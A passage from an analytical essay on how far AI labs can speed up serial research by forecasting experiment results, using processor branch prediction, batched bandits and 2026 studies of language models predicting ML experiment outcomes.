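Full fan-out would complete about ten steps in every row. At p = 0.9, a single chain also completes ten, and best-first speculation completes twice as many with the same machines. At p = 0.99, a single chain already does so well that spreading out the runs adds little.

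### What forecasts change and what they don't

Better forecasts increase the speedup from extra compute. Doubling the number of runs adds one step per round when p is 0.5, about two when p is 0.9, and about twelve when p is 0.99. But the number of steps still grows only with the logarithm of the number of runs. At p = 0.9, going from a thousand runs to a million raises the limit from about 21 steps to about 42, so the lab needs a thousand times the compute to go twice as fast.

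Forecasts also reduce the number of steps lost when each experiment has more possible outcomes. With 1,000 runs, going from two outcomes to three cuts full fan-out from about ten steps per round to about seven. If a forecaster is right 90% of the time and the other two outcomes each have a 5% chance, the limit drops only from 21 steps to 19, by the general version of the formula.

Better forecasts don't increase how much the lab learns in a round, however. A thousand runs can resolve at most about ten bits of uncertainty, whether it comes from ten coin tosses or from 123 results that the lab could forecast with 99% accuracy. With better forecasts, the lab can take more steps in a round because it learns less from each one.

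How much this matters depends on why the lab is running the experiments. Some steps are necessary even when nobody doubts the outcome, such as checking that a new data pipeline works before a large run depends on it. Finishing 100 of those in a day is real progress. But if the lab runs experiments to learn something new, the results it can already forecast are the least useful, and it might skip some of those experiments. At p = 0.99, ten forecasts in a row are all correct about 90% of the time, so a lab could go straight to the eleventh experiment and go back only if something looks wrong. That saves compute as well as time, though it could be hard to tell which of the ten forecasts was wrong.

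Bits are also an incomplete measure of what a lab learns, because they count only the choice of the next experiment. Researchers can learn many other things from a training run, such as how the error changed during training or which kinds of questions the model got wrong.

### The 40-day project with forecasts

With p = 0.9, the lab starts a chain of 22 runs each morning, the longest chain it should build before considering side branches. This completes an average of 9.0 steps a day, so the 40-experiment project takes about 4.4 days and about 98 runs. Full fan-out takes 4 days and 4,092 runs.

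The estimate of 4.4 days is slightly too low, because the project can't finish partway through a round. Counting whole days, the average is about 5.2. The total number of runs falls to about 88, because near the end the lab has fewer than 22 experiments left to start. This is still seven to eight times faster than running one experiment at a time, and it uses a little over twice the compute.

Going much faster takes far more compute. With 1,000 machines, best-first speculation completes about 20 steps a day, so the project takes between two and three days and well over a thousand runs. Full fan-out would need two million runs to be sure of finishing in two days. People who think speculation is affordable can therefore point to a large saving in runs at any speed, while people who think it can't speed up research a hundredfold can point out that steps per day grow only logarithmically with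 the number of machines. They disagree mostly about p, the probability of forecasting each result correctly. At p = 0.6, the same 22 runs a day would complete only 2.5 steps on a single chain, and the project would take more than two weeks.

These figures leave out the work of preparing the runs, just as Pankratov and Alistarh leave out the work of drafting text. Someone has to write the code for all 22 experiments, including the 13 that, on average, turn out to be useless. Human researchers would find this tiresome and might do it badly. AI researchers who work much faster than people could do it while the previous day's runs finish, which is one of the few ways faster thinking helps with a serial chain of experiments.

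### When some results are easier to forecast than others

Some results are easier to forecast than others. A team may be almost sure that a routine test will pass but have no idea whether a new method will work. This variation helps if the forecaster knows which results are doubtful, because the lab can then start a single follow-up run where the result is predictable and runs for several possible outcomes where it is doubtful.

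Suppose half the results are 99% predictable and the other half 81%, so that average accuracy is still 90%. Pankratov and Alistarh found that the limit then depends on the average entropy, which is 0.39 bits instead of 0.47. This raises the limit for 1,000 runs from 21 steps to about 25. A single chain gains nothing if easy and hard steps come in random order, because it depends only on the average accuracy.

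Processor designers have tried this too. Ahuja and colleagues simulated a processor that predicts which side of a branch a program will take, then uses a second predictor to estimate whether that prediction is right. It follows both sides only when confidence is low. With room for four paths at once, it ran 14.4% faster on average than a processor that follows one path, and up to 30% faster on some programs. Programs with very predictable branches gained little but didn't slow down.

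Correct forecasts may also come in streaks. Kobus and Gündüz found that a small model's drafts matched the large model's text for longer than they had calculated from average accuracy, because the two models agreed on many words in a row in some passages. Research could have similar streaks, such as when a lab scales up a method that has already worked several times. A lab that measured its accuracy only on hard, unfamiliar projects would then underestimate how far ahead it could work on routine ones.

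### When the forecaster is wrong about its own accuracy

A forecaster is well calibrated if results it gives a 90% chance happen about 90% of the time. Best-first speculation needs good calibration because it compares probabilities from different parts of the research tree, while single-path speculation needs only the most likely outcome at each step.

Suppose a lab has 450 machines and a forecaster that is right 90% of the time but gives its predictions a 99% probability. If the lab plans with the 99% figure, every run on the main chain looks more useful than any side branch, so it puts all 450 machines there and completes 10 steps per round. If it planned with 90%, it would complete 18.

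Understating accuracy is just as harmful. If the same forecaster gave every result a 50% chance, the lab would have no reason to prefer one branch to another. It would go back to running every branch, and 450 machines would complete between eight and nine steps.

In Pankratov and Alistarh's general rule, cross-entropy replaces entropy when the stated probabilities are wrong. Cross-entropy is the average of log2(1/q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to the result that happened. For the forecaster who claims 99% accuracy but is right 90% of the time, it is 0.68 bits instead of 0.47. With very many machines, each doubling of compute then adds about 1.5 steps per round instead of 2.1. Cross-entropy is infinite if the forecaster gives zero probability to a result that happens, so they treat these cases separately. These cases have the same effect as surprises.

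A lab that records its forecasts can check its calibration with little extra work, since every finished experiment tests one of them. It would need a few hundred results to tell 90% accuracy from 95% with any confidence, and the projects and the forecaster might have changed by then.

The rule of picking the likeliest run also needs adjusting when runs use different amounts of compute. Suppose the optimizer team thinks there is an 80% chance it will want the test on the larger model, which uses as much compute as ten small runs, and a 15% chance it will want the small rerun with a lower learning rate. Per unit of compute, the rerun is almost twice as likely to save a day. A team short of compute should start the rerun first, even though it probably won't need the result.

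## The case that many experiments need not wait

So far, every result in the 40-experiment project has changed which experiment comes next, but in real projects a team would run many experiments whatever the previous result was. For example, if the optimizer team also has a new set of training data to try, it will run that test whether the new optimizer is faster, unstable or no different. An experiment that is worth running whatever the previous result is an *outcome-independent step*. A lab can start one immediately, without forecasting anything, and the lab will always use the result.

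If many steps are like this, experiments depend on one another less than the research tree implies, and a lab could avoid a lot of waiting without guessing earlier results.

### Code that runs either way

Much of the code after a branch runs whichever way the branch goes. Lam and Wilson give the example of a program that sets b to 1 if a is negative and then sets c to 2. Only the first assignment depends on the comparison. A simple processor that predicts the branch wrongly discards everything it did after the branch, so it has to set c to 2 again. Computer scientists call the second assignment *control-independent*, and a processor that detects this can keep the result.

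Lam and Wilson measured how much this helps on their seven non-numerical programs. A machine that predicted branches, but discarded everything after a wrong prediction, averaged 6.80 instructions at a time. A machine that made no predictions, but knew which instructions each branch affected and could work on several parts of the program at once, did about as well, averaging 6.96. A machine that did both averaged 39.62, still well short of the 158.26 averaged by a machine that knew every branch result in advance.

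*Branch Effect Reduction Techniques* reports speedups for Uht's processor design, which combined best-first speculation with control independence, so that code need not wait for a branch that has no effect on it. On five programs from the SPECint92 benchmark, with a predictor that was right 90.5% of the time, best-first speculation alone gave a speedup of 8.5 and control independence alone gave 2.1. With both, and room for 100 stretches of code at once, the speedup was 31.9. Perfect knowledge of every branch would have given 53.8. The two techniques work better together because a wrong prediction wastes much less work when the processor has to discard only the code that the branch affects.

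These simulations made assumptions that favoured the idea. Rotenberg, Jacobson and Smith point out in *A Study of Control Independence in Superscalar Processors* that the earlier studies put no limit on how many instructions a processor could keep in progress, and that Lam and Wilson ignored the wrong values that code on a mistaken path leaves behind. Rotenberg's team simulated a processor that fetches up to 16 instructions per cycle from one place in the program and keeps at most a few hundred in progress. In an idealised version, keeping the control-independent work closed up to half the gap between real and perfect branch prediction. In a more detailed simulation, it typically made the processor 10 to 30% faster. The biggest loss came from wrong-path instructions, which took up room until the processor detected the misprediction.

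A lab has an advantage over that processor because it can start an experiment from any part of a project, while the processor has to fetch instructions in order. A lab with several teams is closer to the machine that averaged 39.62, as long as someone has worked out which experiments don't depend on the others.

### The 40 experiments with fewer decisions

Suppose only every fourth result changes what the team does next. The team can run experiments 1 to 4 together. The result of experiment 4 determines which of two versions of the next four experiments the team needs. Covering both versions takes eight runs, and covering the four possible versions of the group after that takes sixteen. Eight groups take 4 + 8 + 16 + ... + 512 = 1,020 runs and complete 32 steps in one round. If every result mattered, 1,023 runs would complete only ten steps.

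If one result in m affects which experiment to run next, and that result has two possible follow-ups, P runs cover m × log2(P/m + 1) steps. The number of steps still grows logarithmically with P, but when m is 4, doubling the runs adds about four steps, compared with one when every result matters.

This still assumes that the two versions of the project have nothing in common after experiment 4. The two sides of a branch in a program usually meet again, and the same might happen in a research project. Suppose the result of experiment 4 affects only experiment 5, so experiments 6, 7 and 8 are the same either way. Each decision like this adds one extra run instead of doubling the number of versions.

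The table shows what the 40-experiment project takes in each case. In the middle column, the lab starts each experiment as soon as it knows the experiment is needed, and never earlier on a guess.

| Results that change what comes next | Without guessing | Covering every outcome on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| Every result | 40 days, 40 runs | 1 day, about 1.1 trillion runs |
| Every fourth, and the paths stay apart | 10 days, 40 runs | 1 day, 4,092 runs |
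| Every fourth, and the paths rejoin after one experiment | 2 days, 40 runs | 1 day, 49 runs |

In the last row, the lab runs 31 experiments on the first day and the other nine on the second, a twentyfold speedup with no wasted runs. The compute needed to look ahead therefore depends at least as much on whether the paths rejoin afterwards as on how many results matter.

A lab can also look more steps ahead when fewer results matter, because a wrong forecast of a result that changes nothing does not lower its decision accuracy. If a quarter of results are deciding and the lab forecasts those correctly 90% of the time, its decision accuracy is 97.5%. The ceiling for a single chain then rises from 10 steps per round to 40. In the middle row of the table, a lab that starts every remaining experiment on the forecast path each morning would finish in 1.9 days on average, using about 58 runs. When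 every result mattered, the chain of 22 runs took 5.2 days and used about 88 runs in total.

Outcome-independent steps might still be useful after a surprise. If one result in five is unlisted, but a surprise matters only at every fourth step, the limit rises from 5 steps per round to 20. That estimate is probably too optimistic. For example, if the surprise is that held-out data leaked into the training data, the other runs are probably spoiled too, because they used the same data.

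### The same question but a different run

The last row of the table also requires experiments 6, 7 and 8 to be the same runs on both paths. The optimizer team wants to test its new data whichever optimizer wins. But if it tests the data with the optimizer that turns out to lose, the result might not carry over, and the team may have to repeat the test with the winner.

Processors run into this as well. Code that runs whichever way a branch goes may still use a number calculated on one side of it. If the processor guessed the wrong side, it has to run that code again with the right number. This was uncommon in simulations by Rotenberg and colleagues. When the processor discovered a wrong guess after the two paths had met, it had on average about 50 to 120 instructions in progress that would run either way, depending on the program. Only two or three of them needed a new input, although any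 instructions that used their results also had to run again.

Research is probably worse in this respect because most experiments start from the team's best recipe so far. If a lab tests ten autoresearch edits at once and keeps the first, it has tested the other nine on an out-of-date script.

A team can avoid this by testing every change against the same baseline and later combining the ones that help. If it has seven unrelated changes and already has the baseline result, it can test them all in one round with seven runs, none of them wasted. In the learning-rate search, where the results overlapped, seven runs halved the range only three times.

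The team still needs at least one more round to test the winning changes together, because changes that help separately may clash. Testing every combination of seven changes would take 128 runs, but a lab with spare machines can test combinations of a few changes at a time. This is roughly what SkyPilot's agent did. It ran about 910 experiments, many of them in grids of 10 to 13 that varied several settings together. In one batch it tried six model widths at once and saw immediately which was best. SkyPilot says the grids caught interactions between settings that one-at-a-time testing would miss. This evidence comes from a single run of the agent, but the method is standard and there is no obvious reason to doubt that it saved rounds.

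### When a few rounds are enough

Mathematicians have worked out how many rounds of testing some problems need when each round can include a very large number of tests. Some need about five rounds, but for others, adding tests to each round barely helps.

The *bandit problem* is an example of the easy kind. A decision-maker has a fixed list of options with unknown average payoffs, and each trial of an option gives a noisy reading of its payoff. The decision-maker tries to limit *regret*, the total payoff lost compared with always choosing the best option. A lab choosing among 20 training recipes has a problem like this if it counts runs spent on poor recipes as losses.

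*Batched bandit problems* (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2015) studies a version with two options. Its main motivation is clinical trials, where doctors treat patients in groups and can't wait for one patient's outcome before treating the next. The method splits each group equally between two treatments until one is clearly better, and everyone afterwards gets that one. If neither is clearly better before the last group, that whole group gets the treatment with the better average so far.

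When T trials are run in M groups, worst-case regret grows roughly as T^(1/(2 - 2^(1-M))), compared with roughly the square root of T when trials are chosen one at a time. For a million trials, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, regret is 10,000 with two groups, about 2,700 with three and about 1,600 with four, compared with 1,000 when trials are chosen one at a time.

| Number of rounds | Regret, roughly |
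|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 1,250 |
| 1,000,000 (one trial at a time) | 1,000 |

By this rough measure, five rounds do nearly as well as a million because the early rounds are small. With three rounds, for example, the first ends after about 2,700 trials and the second after about 139,000, so a bad option never gets many trials before the decision-maker has good evidence against it. The total number of trials is the same in every row, so using fewer rounds saves time with almost no loss.

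Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extended this to any number of options. Their method tries all remaining options equally often in each round, then drops those clearly worse than the best. The number of rounds it needs grows only as log log T, which is between four and five when T is a million trials, using base-2 logarithms. Having more options raises the regret but hardly changes the number of rounds. They also proved that no method can succeed with substantially fewer rounds, even one that decides the size of each round after seeing earlier results.

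When some options are much better than others, choosing trials one at a time gives lower regret than in the worst case, and matching it with batches takes more rounds. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) gives a simple method that comes within a constant factor of that regret, using a number of rounds proportional to log T, where T is the number of trials.

### When extra tests barely help

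Parallelism helps much less in convex optimization. The task is to find the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function, which may have thousands or millions of variables. An algorithm can evaluate the function's height and slope at any point, and a parallel algorithm can do this at many points in each round.

Arkadi Nemirovski gave the first result on this in *On Parallel Complexity of Nonsmooth Convex Optimization* (1994). He showed that with n variables and K queries per round, the number of rounds must be at least proportional to

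(n / ln(2Kn))^(1/3) × ln(1/ε)

where ln is the natural logarithm and ε is the error the algorithm is allowed. K appears only inside a logarithm. For a million variables, going from one query per round to a million lowers this minimum by only a fifth. But it is only a minimum. An algorithm that makes one query at a time needs a number proportional to n × ln(1/ε), which is far higher, so the formula alone leaves room for parallel queries to save a lot of time.

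Balkanski and Singer (2018) proved in *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization* that, for some functions of n variables, making many queries per round reduces the error no faster than making one, up to about n^(1/3) rounds. This holds when the number of queries per round is any fixed power of n, such as n^2 or n^10. With one query or many, the error shrinks as one over the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. Bubeck, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Complexity of Highly Parallel Non-Smooth Convex Optimization*, raised the limit from n^(1/3) rounds to the square root of n. For a million variables, that is from about 100 rounds to about 1,000, ignoring logarithmic factors. Beyond the square root of n, parallel queries start to help.

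The proofs use a function with a series of hidden directions, and an algorithm has to find nearly all of them to get close to the bottom. A query at any point returns the height and slope of only one piece of the function. Balkanski and Singer arranged the pieces so that the first undiscovered direction masks all the later ones. In a space with that many dimensions, a random guess is almost certainly nearly perpendicular to the right direction, and even a billion guesses are very unlikely to include a useful one. So each round uncovers about one new direction, however many queries it contains.

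The bandit problem is easy to run in parallel because every option can be tried in the first round, and the only obstacle is noise, which more trials reduce. In the hard optimization problems, the useful second query depends on a direction that the first round reveals, and there are far too many possible directions to try them all. Whether a lab can avoid waiting therefore depends largely on whether it can list the useful experiments in advance.

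Some optimization problems are much closer to the bandit end. Balkanski and Singer mention functions that are a sum of many separate parts, such as the errors on different training examples, which different machines can calculate at the same time. They also mention choosing a limited number of items when each one adds less the more have already been chosen. A team choosing 20 of 1,000 data sources might face a similar problem. Until recently, the number of rounds needed by the best methods with good guarantees grew in proportion to the number of items, but with newer methods it grows only in proportion to the logarithm of that number.

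### The reply from exploratory research

The main objection is that exploratory research looks more like the hidden directions than the slot machines. In debugging, for example, a training run crashes after ten minutes, the team fixes the bug, and the next run crashes after two hours because of a different bug. A thousand copies of the first run would all have crashed at the same line, and the team would have learned nothing about the second bug.

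An unexpected result can also change the question. If the team traces the new optimizer's instability to a few corrupted training files, the next experiment is about cleaning the data, and running more optimizer experiments in advance would not have included it.

This objection seems right about some research, but the hidden-direction functions are an extreme case. Balkanski and Singer chose them to be as hard as possible, while the bugs in a training run are not deliberately arranged so that each one hides the next. Teams can often split a problem up, for example by checking the data, the optimizer and the evaluation code separately, and can find bugs in all three on the same day.

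Most of the evidence from automated research concerns easier work. SkyPilot's ninefold speedup came from tuning a script that already worked, so it is weak evidence about projects where the team doesn't yet know what to measure.

A small share of dependent experiments can delay a whole project. If 10 of the 40 experiments form a chain in which each depends on the result of the one before, the project takes at least ten days unless the team guesses results in advance, even if it runs the other 30 on the first morning. Those 10 might also be the most important.

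### What research logs would have to show

Researchers could measure the share of steps that don't depend on earlier results, but an ordinary log of experiments isn't enough. Red Hat (2026), the software company, ran autoresearch on its own platform and reported 198 experiments, of which the agent kept 29. The other 169 edits, or 85%, left the script as it was. If the agent would have proposed the same edits without seeing the failures, a lab with enough GPUs could have tested at once every edit up to and including the next successful one. The run would then have taken about 30 rounds instead of 198.

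A failed edit leaves the script unchanged, but it may still affect what the agent tries next. If a larger learning rate makes things worse, the agent may try a smaller one, or stop adjusting the learning rate and change the model's width instead. Counting kept and discarded edits doesn't separate these cases from the ones where the agent moved on to the next idea on its list.

To separate them, a log would have to record the agent's plan before and after each result. It would also need the full settings of every run, because a test of the same idea on a different script is a different run. And it would have to cover what the agent would have done after results that didn't happen. Lam and Wilson had a similar difficulty, since their recordings contained only the path each program took. They could work out which instructions depended on which branches by analysing the program itself, but a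 research project has no such program to analyse.

With an AI agent, researchers could get the missing paths by replaying the log. They would take the record up to some experiment, replace the real result with a different plausible one, and let the agent choose the next run. If it chooses the same run with the same settings whichever result it sees, the step is outcome-independent. Agents sometimes choose differently even when nothing has changed, so the researchers would also have to replay the real result several times and compare how often the choice changes in each case. Continuing each replay for a few more experiments would show whether the paths rejoin.

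Human teams can't replay a project without remembering it, but before each result arrives they could write down what they would run next after each likely outcome. This takes a few minutes per experiment and only works for the outcomes they think of.

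## How well AI systems forecast the results of experiments

When an experiment depends on earlier results, a lab can start it before those results are known only by forecasting them. How far ahead the lab can work depends mostly on its decision accuracy, p. In 2026 several research groups measured how well large language models forecast machine-learning results, reporting figures such as the error in a predicted score or how often a model picks the better of two ideas. None of them measured p, so estimating it from those figures requires some assumptions.

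### Will a change help or hurt?

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) starts from working solutions to eight old Kaggle contests, which are public machine-learning competitions. Three AI models each proposed four changes to every solution, then two further changes to each of the four new versions, making 288 changes in all. The researchers asked for half to improve the score and half to worsen it. The model that proposed a change also wrote the code, and the researchers ran it once. Five frontier models then predicted the new score from the old code, its score and the change. The analysis covers the 269 changes left after removing failed runs and unusable predictions.

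Claude Opus 5.5 did best, predicting the right direction for 82% of the changes, and Kimi K3 did worst, with 69%. Going by the rates in the paper, only about 43% of the changes improved the score, so always answering "worse" would have been right about 57% of the time.

An agent like Karpathy's autoresearch keeps an edit that helps and drops one that doesn't, so its decision depends almost entirely on the direction of the change. If p were 0.82 at every step, a single chain of forecasts would complete at most 5.6 steps per round on average. The 40-experiment project would then take about eight days, provided the lab started every remaining experiment on the forecast path each morning. With Kimi K3's 69%, the chain would complete at most 3.2 steps per round on average, and the project would take about 13 days.

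In real tuning, though, most edits fail. Red Hat's autoresearch agent dropped 85% of its edits, so a forecaster that always answered "no improvement" would have been right 85% of the time, which is more often than Claude Opus 5.5 was on the balanced set.

A skilled forecaster would still help in a project like Red Hat's, because it would show the lab where to hedge. Suppose it recognises 82% of the good edits and 82% of the bad ones. Its predictions of failure would be right 96% of the time, but its predictions of success only 44% of the time, because bad edits are so much more common. Failure is the more likely result whichever it predicts, so p stays at 85%. But a lab with 1,000 machines could concentrate its side branches on the quarter or so of steps where the forecaster predicts success, since those have nearly even odds. By the entropy formula, that raises the limit from about 17 steps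 per round to about 23.

Accuracy also varied a lot between tasks. Claude Opus 5.5's predictions tracked the real changes closely on a task about toxic comments (an R² of 0.94, where 1 is perfect) but poorly on identifying dog breeds (0.39). GPT-6 Astra's R² ranged from 0.02 to 0.81. A lab therefore can't assume that the p it measures on one project will hold for the next.

Some of the errors are probably due to noise. Many changes barely moved the score, and for those the direction may depend on how the data happened to be split. Every model did better when the researchers left out the small changes. Each run was limited to 15 minutes, and the researchers say they don't know how well a perfect forecaster could have done.

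### A close forecast can pick the wrong experiment

An error in a forecast score matters only if it changes which experiment the team runs next. Suppose the optimizer team will move to the larger model only if the new optimizer cuts the small model's error by at least 2%. A forecast of 1.9% when the real figure is 2.1% is almost exactly right, but it leads the team to the wrong experiment. If the forecast is 10% and the real figure is 3%, the team still runs the right test even though the forecast is far off.

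*U-Calibration* (2023), a theory paper, separates how well a forecaster predicts from how well an agent does by acting on the forecasts. Researchers can score the forecaster by comparing its predictions with events. The agent's results also depend on its utility function, meaning what it gains or loses from each action in each situation. Two teams with different thresholds for acting could therefore get very different value from the same forecasts.

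It is hard to say what the best-known error figure for forecasts of experiment scores means for speculation. The figure comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark that mainly tests how well AI models choose experiments. One part of the work used 1,173 experiments that models and human experts had already run on four research tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn gave AI models the description of each experiment, along with the earlier experiments from the same run and their scores, and asked them to predict its validation score.

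Jaffe and Sherburn divided each error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in that run, so an error of 1 equals the average earlier change. Using the last score as the forecast gave an error of 0.608, and using the best score so far gave 0.561. Even a perfect forecaster would make some errors, because the same experiment gives slightly different results each time. They estimated this minimum error at 0.211 by running 24 experiments nine times each with new random seeds. The best models' error was about halfway between the last-score baseline and this minimum, or roughly 0.41.

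A forecast that simply repeats the last score is off, on average, by the average size of the real change. The model's error of 0.41 is therefore about two-thirds as large as the average change it is trying to predict, which often leaves it unclear whether a new experiment beat the previous one. That accuracy might still be good enough for a team that only cares about large improvements, but the data don't show which differences would have changed anyone's plan.

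Jaffe and Sherburn extrapolate that models will close 90% of the gap by October 2030, with a range from October 2029 to December 2031. The error would then be about 0.25, or two-fifths of an average change. They built the noise minimum into their fitted curve as its end point, so the date assumes that models will eventually reach it. They also excluded any experiment whose description referred to an earlier one, because they wanted descriptions that made sense alone. The excluded experiments probably depend most on previous results, so the test is least informative about the steps that a lab would most need to forecast.

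### Reading the first part of a training run

In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well 11 language models could predict the rest of a training curve from its first 20%. They collected 682 real training runs and also gave the models each run's settings, description and code. Their skill score is 0 for a forecast that repeats the last value shown and 1 for a perfect forecast.

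The easy cases were smooth loss curves, which show a model's error during training. The best language model scored 0.66 on these, compared with 0.62 for a curve-fitting program given no information about the experiment. Reward curves from reinforcement learning are much noisier, and the best scores on them were 0.43 for a language model and 0.13 for curve fitting. On runs from the public Hugging Face site, which often have sparse logs, Claude Opus 5 scored only 0.31.

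The same paper has the most direct evidence that accuracy in forecasting scores can differ from accuracy in making decisions. Zhao and colleagues used the forecasts to choose which run in a group to continue after the first fifth of training, and measured how much training this saved. Across the language models, forecasting skill and compute saved were only weakly related (correlation 0.23). One reason is that a forecaster that is wrong by the same amount on every run in a group gets a lower skill score but still ranks the runs correctly.

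On two sets of pretraining runs, continuing only the run that GPT-5.6 Sol forecast would finish best gave nearly the best final loss. Getting an equally good result by continuing the runs that were ahead when the forecast was made required keeping several of them, so using the forecast took 33.5% less compute on one set and 42.6% less on the other. On fine-tuning and reinforcement learning runs, choosing by forecast was no better than keeping the current leaders.

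Zhao and colleagues also trained 72 small models, half of them with a code change that took effect only after the part of the run that the forecasters saw. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both picked the better run in all 36 pairs that differed by this change. These pairs all test the same change under different settings and random seeds, so the result is closer to one correct judgement confirmed 36 times than to evidence that p is close to 1. Claude Opus 5 picked correctly in 73% of the pairs that differed in the length of the cooldown, the phase at the end of training when the learning rate falls.

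A lab could use forecasts like these by waiting until a run is a fifth finished before starting the follow-up, but this isn't always faster. Suppose a forecast made at the start is right with probability p, and one made after a fifth of the run is right with probability q. If the lab starts the follow-up at once, a correct forecast adds no delay and a wrong one adds a full round, so each step takes 1 - p rounds on average. If it waits, a correct forecast adds 0.2 of a round and a wrong one still adds a full round, so each step takes 0.2q + (1 - q) rounds on average. Waiting is faster only if q is more than 1.25 times p.

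A lab whose early forecasts are right 60% of the time would therefore save time by waiting only if that raised its accuracy above 75%. A lab already at 80% can't save time this way, however informative the early curve is, but it can still save compute by cancelling follow-ups that no longer look useful.

Failures were the hardest to forecast. In a test with 100 failed runs and 200 similar healthy ones, the best language models ranked a failing run as riskier than a healthy one about three times in four, even just before the failure. When methods were allowed to falsely flag up to one in five healthy runs, only one caught at least half of the failures, and it relied on the same signal that the researchers had used to label many of them. This is a serious weakness for the optimizer team, because an unstable run is one of the three results that lead to a different next experiment.

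### Records of past experiments

Forecasts get much better when the forecaster has seen similar experiments. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Amazon researchers, used 2,653 experiments that had taken about 172,000 H100 GPU-hours. The experiments came from nine research settings, such as pretraining a particular small model or speeding up a model's answers. The researchers gave Claude Opus 5 a description of a setting and a proposed change, and asked it to predict how much the change would improve the result.

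A rank correlation measured how well the order of the predictions matched the order of the real results. It is 1 if the two orders match and 0 if they are unrelated. In five settings, the average was 0.506 when the model saw no past records and 0.774 when it saw records from the same setting. In a separate test on five pretraining settings, giving the model records from the other four settings raised the average from 0.628 to 0.729. Two simple statistical methods given the same records did worse on average in both tests.

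Adding records improved forecasts much more than extra reasoning did. In one setting, raising Claude Opus 5's reasoning effort from the lowest level to the highest increased the correlation from 0.609 to 0.648, while adding records at the lowest effort increased it to 0.892. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that showing GPT-5.6 Sol the complete curves of three related runs cut its error by 39%, while giving the models tools and letting them work as agents added little.

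The records also led to better choices. Wang and colleagues measured how much improvement was lost by missing the best of 16 candidate changes when only three could be run. Records from the same setting cut this loss by 58% on average, and records from other settings cut it by 52% in the separate test. In a longer test with eight rounds of three experiments, starting with records from the same setting increased the best improvement found by 15.8%.

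These tests only required the model to look one step ahead, because every change in a setting started from the same reference recipe. A lab running a serial chain early has to forecast the effect of a change to a script that may not exist yet, and it has to do this without the results of the runs in progress, which are probably the most relevant records.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, show what can happen when a forecaster's records fall behind. They trained one AI model to propose changes to language models, and rewarded it according to another model's forecasts instead of real training runs. The forecaster started with 100 real records. At intervals, they ran some of the proposals with the highest forecasts and added the results to its records.

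They then checked how often the forecaster ranked two proposals in the right order. With updated records, accuracy stayed between 61% and 69%. When they kept the original 100 records throughout, it fell from 72% early in training to 37% at the end, worse than chance. In one case, the forecaster predicted that a change to the optimizer would help, but it did harm. With the original records, the share of proposals for that model that included the change grew from 30% to 79%. Adding the real results reduced the share to 8%.

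This was a harsher test than a lab would face when looking a few steps ahead, because training pushed the proposer towards whatever the forecaster overrated. But any lab that chooses experiments for their good forecasts will have a milder version of the same problem, so the assumption that p stays constant along a chain is probably too optimistic.

### Forecasting what a program will print

*MLE-World* comes closer to forecasting a decision. It trains a small language model on about 497,000 logged runs from AI agents working on 17 Kaggle tasks. Given a new program, the model predicts what the program will print, including any error message and the final validation score. The researchers tested it on 1,700 other programs for the same tasks.

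The trained model's predicted output matched the real output for 77.9% of the programs, compared with 41.1% for the best of the much larger models tested without extra training. Its predicted score was within 5% of the real one 78.1% of the time, compared with about 55% for methods that copied a score from the training records.

The agent that writes these programs debugs a program that crashes and tries to improve one that works. MLE-World correctly predicted whether there would be an error, and which type, for 86.4% of programs, so an agent using its predictions would choose correctly between debugging and improving at least that often. If the agent only had to make that choice, the ceiling for a single chain would be 7.4 steps per round. The right fix also depends on the actual error, and if the entire predicted output has to match the real one, the ceiling is 4.5 steps.

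On three tasks outside its training, the output matched only 53.3% of the time, which lowers the limit to 2.1 steps. Most research that a lab would want to speed up is probably more like these new tasks, although a lab with good logs could keep training its forecaster during a project.

### Converting the scores into steps per round

Picking the better of two ideas is a rough proxy for a decision with two possible results. If a lab's next experiment builds on whichever idea wins, a forecaster that picks the winner 70% of the time has a p of about 0.7. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that language models picked the better of two machine-learning solutions in 61.5% of 18,438 comparisons after reading a verified report on the data.

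If the forecasts and the real results both follow bell curves, Wang and colleagues' rank correlation of 0.506 means that the forecaster puts about 68% of pairs in the right order, and their 0.774 means about 79%.

The table gives the ceiling for a single chain, 1/(1 - p), assuming that every step has two possible next experiments, that accuracy doesn't fall for steps further ahead, and that every result is on the lab's list.

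| Study | What counts as a correct forecast | Accuracy | Most steps per round, single chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | Direction of a change, best model | 82% | 5.6 |
| Bansal and colleagues | Direction of a change, worst model | 69% | 3.2 |
| Wang and colleagues | Better of two changes, with records from the same setting | about 79% | 4.7 |
| Wang and colleagues | Better of two changes, no records | about 68% | 3.1 |
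| Zhao and colleagues | Better of two runs with different cooldowns | 73% | 3.7 |
| Lin and colleagues | Better of two proposals, records updated | 61 to 69% | 2.6 to 3.2 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Better of two solutions | 61.5% | 2.6 |

Most of these figures are between 2.5 and 5 steps per round, which is a useful speedup for a lab with a few machines but well below the ten steps at p = 0.9.

Large labs would gain less from these forecasts than one might expect. With 1,000 machines and two possible results per step, full fan-out completes about ten steps per round without forecasts. Best-first speculation could complete at most 10.4 steps if the forecasts were 61.5% accurate, and at most 14.7 if they were 82% accurate.

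Forecasts help more when each step has more possible results, but they are harder to get right. A forecaster that orders 79% of pairs correctly would find the best of three ideas about 70% of the time, if the bell-curve assumption holds. With 1,000 machines, that accuracy raises the limit from about seven steps per round to about nine.

Pairwise accuracy may overstate or understate p. When two ideas score almost the same, a forecaster that confuses them loses very little performance, but the next experiment still starts from a different script. On the other hand, many teams would respond to either result the same way, for example by combining the two ideas.

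### Can the lab trust the probabilities?

Best-first speculation also needs to know how likely each forecast is to be right. The evidence on this is mixed.

The most discouraging result comes from *SciPredict* (2026), which asked frontier models to predict the results of real experiments in the natural sciences. They were right between 14% and 26% of the time, compared with about 20% for human experts. The models' ratings of their own confidence, and of how feasible each result was to predict, had no relation to their accuracy. The experts' ratings did track their accuracy, so the experts had a better idea of when to trust their own predictions.

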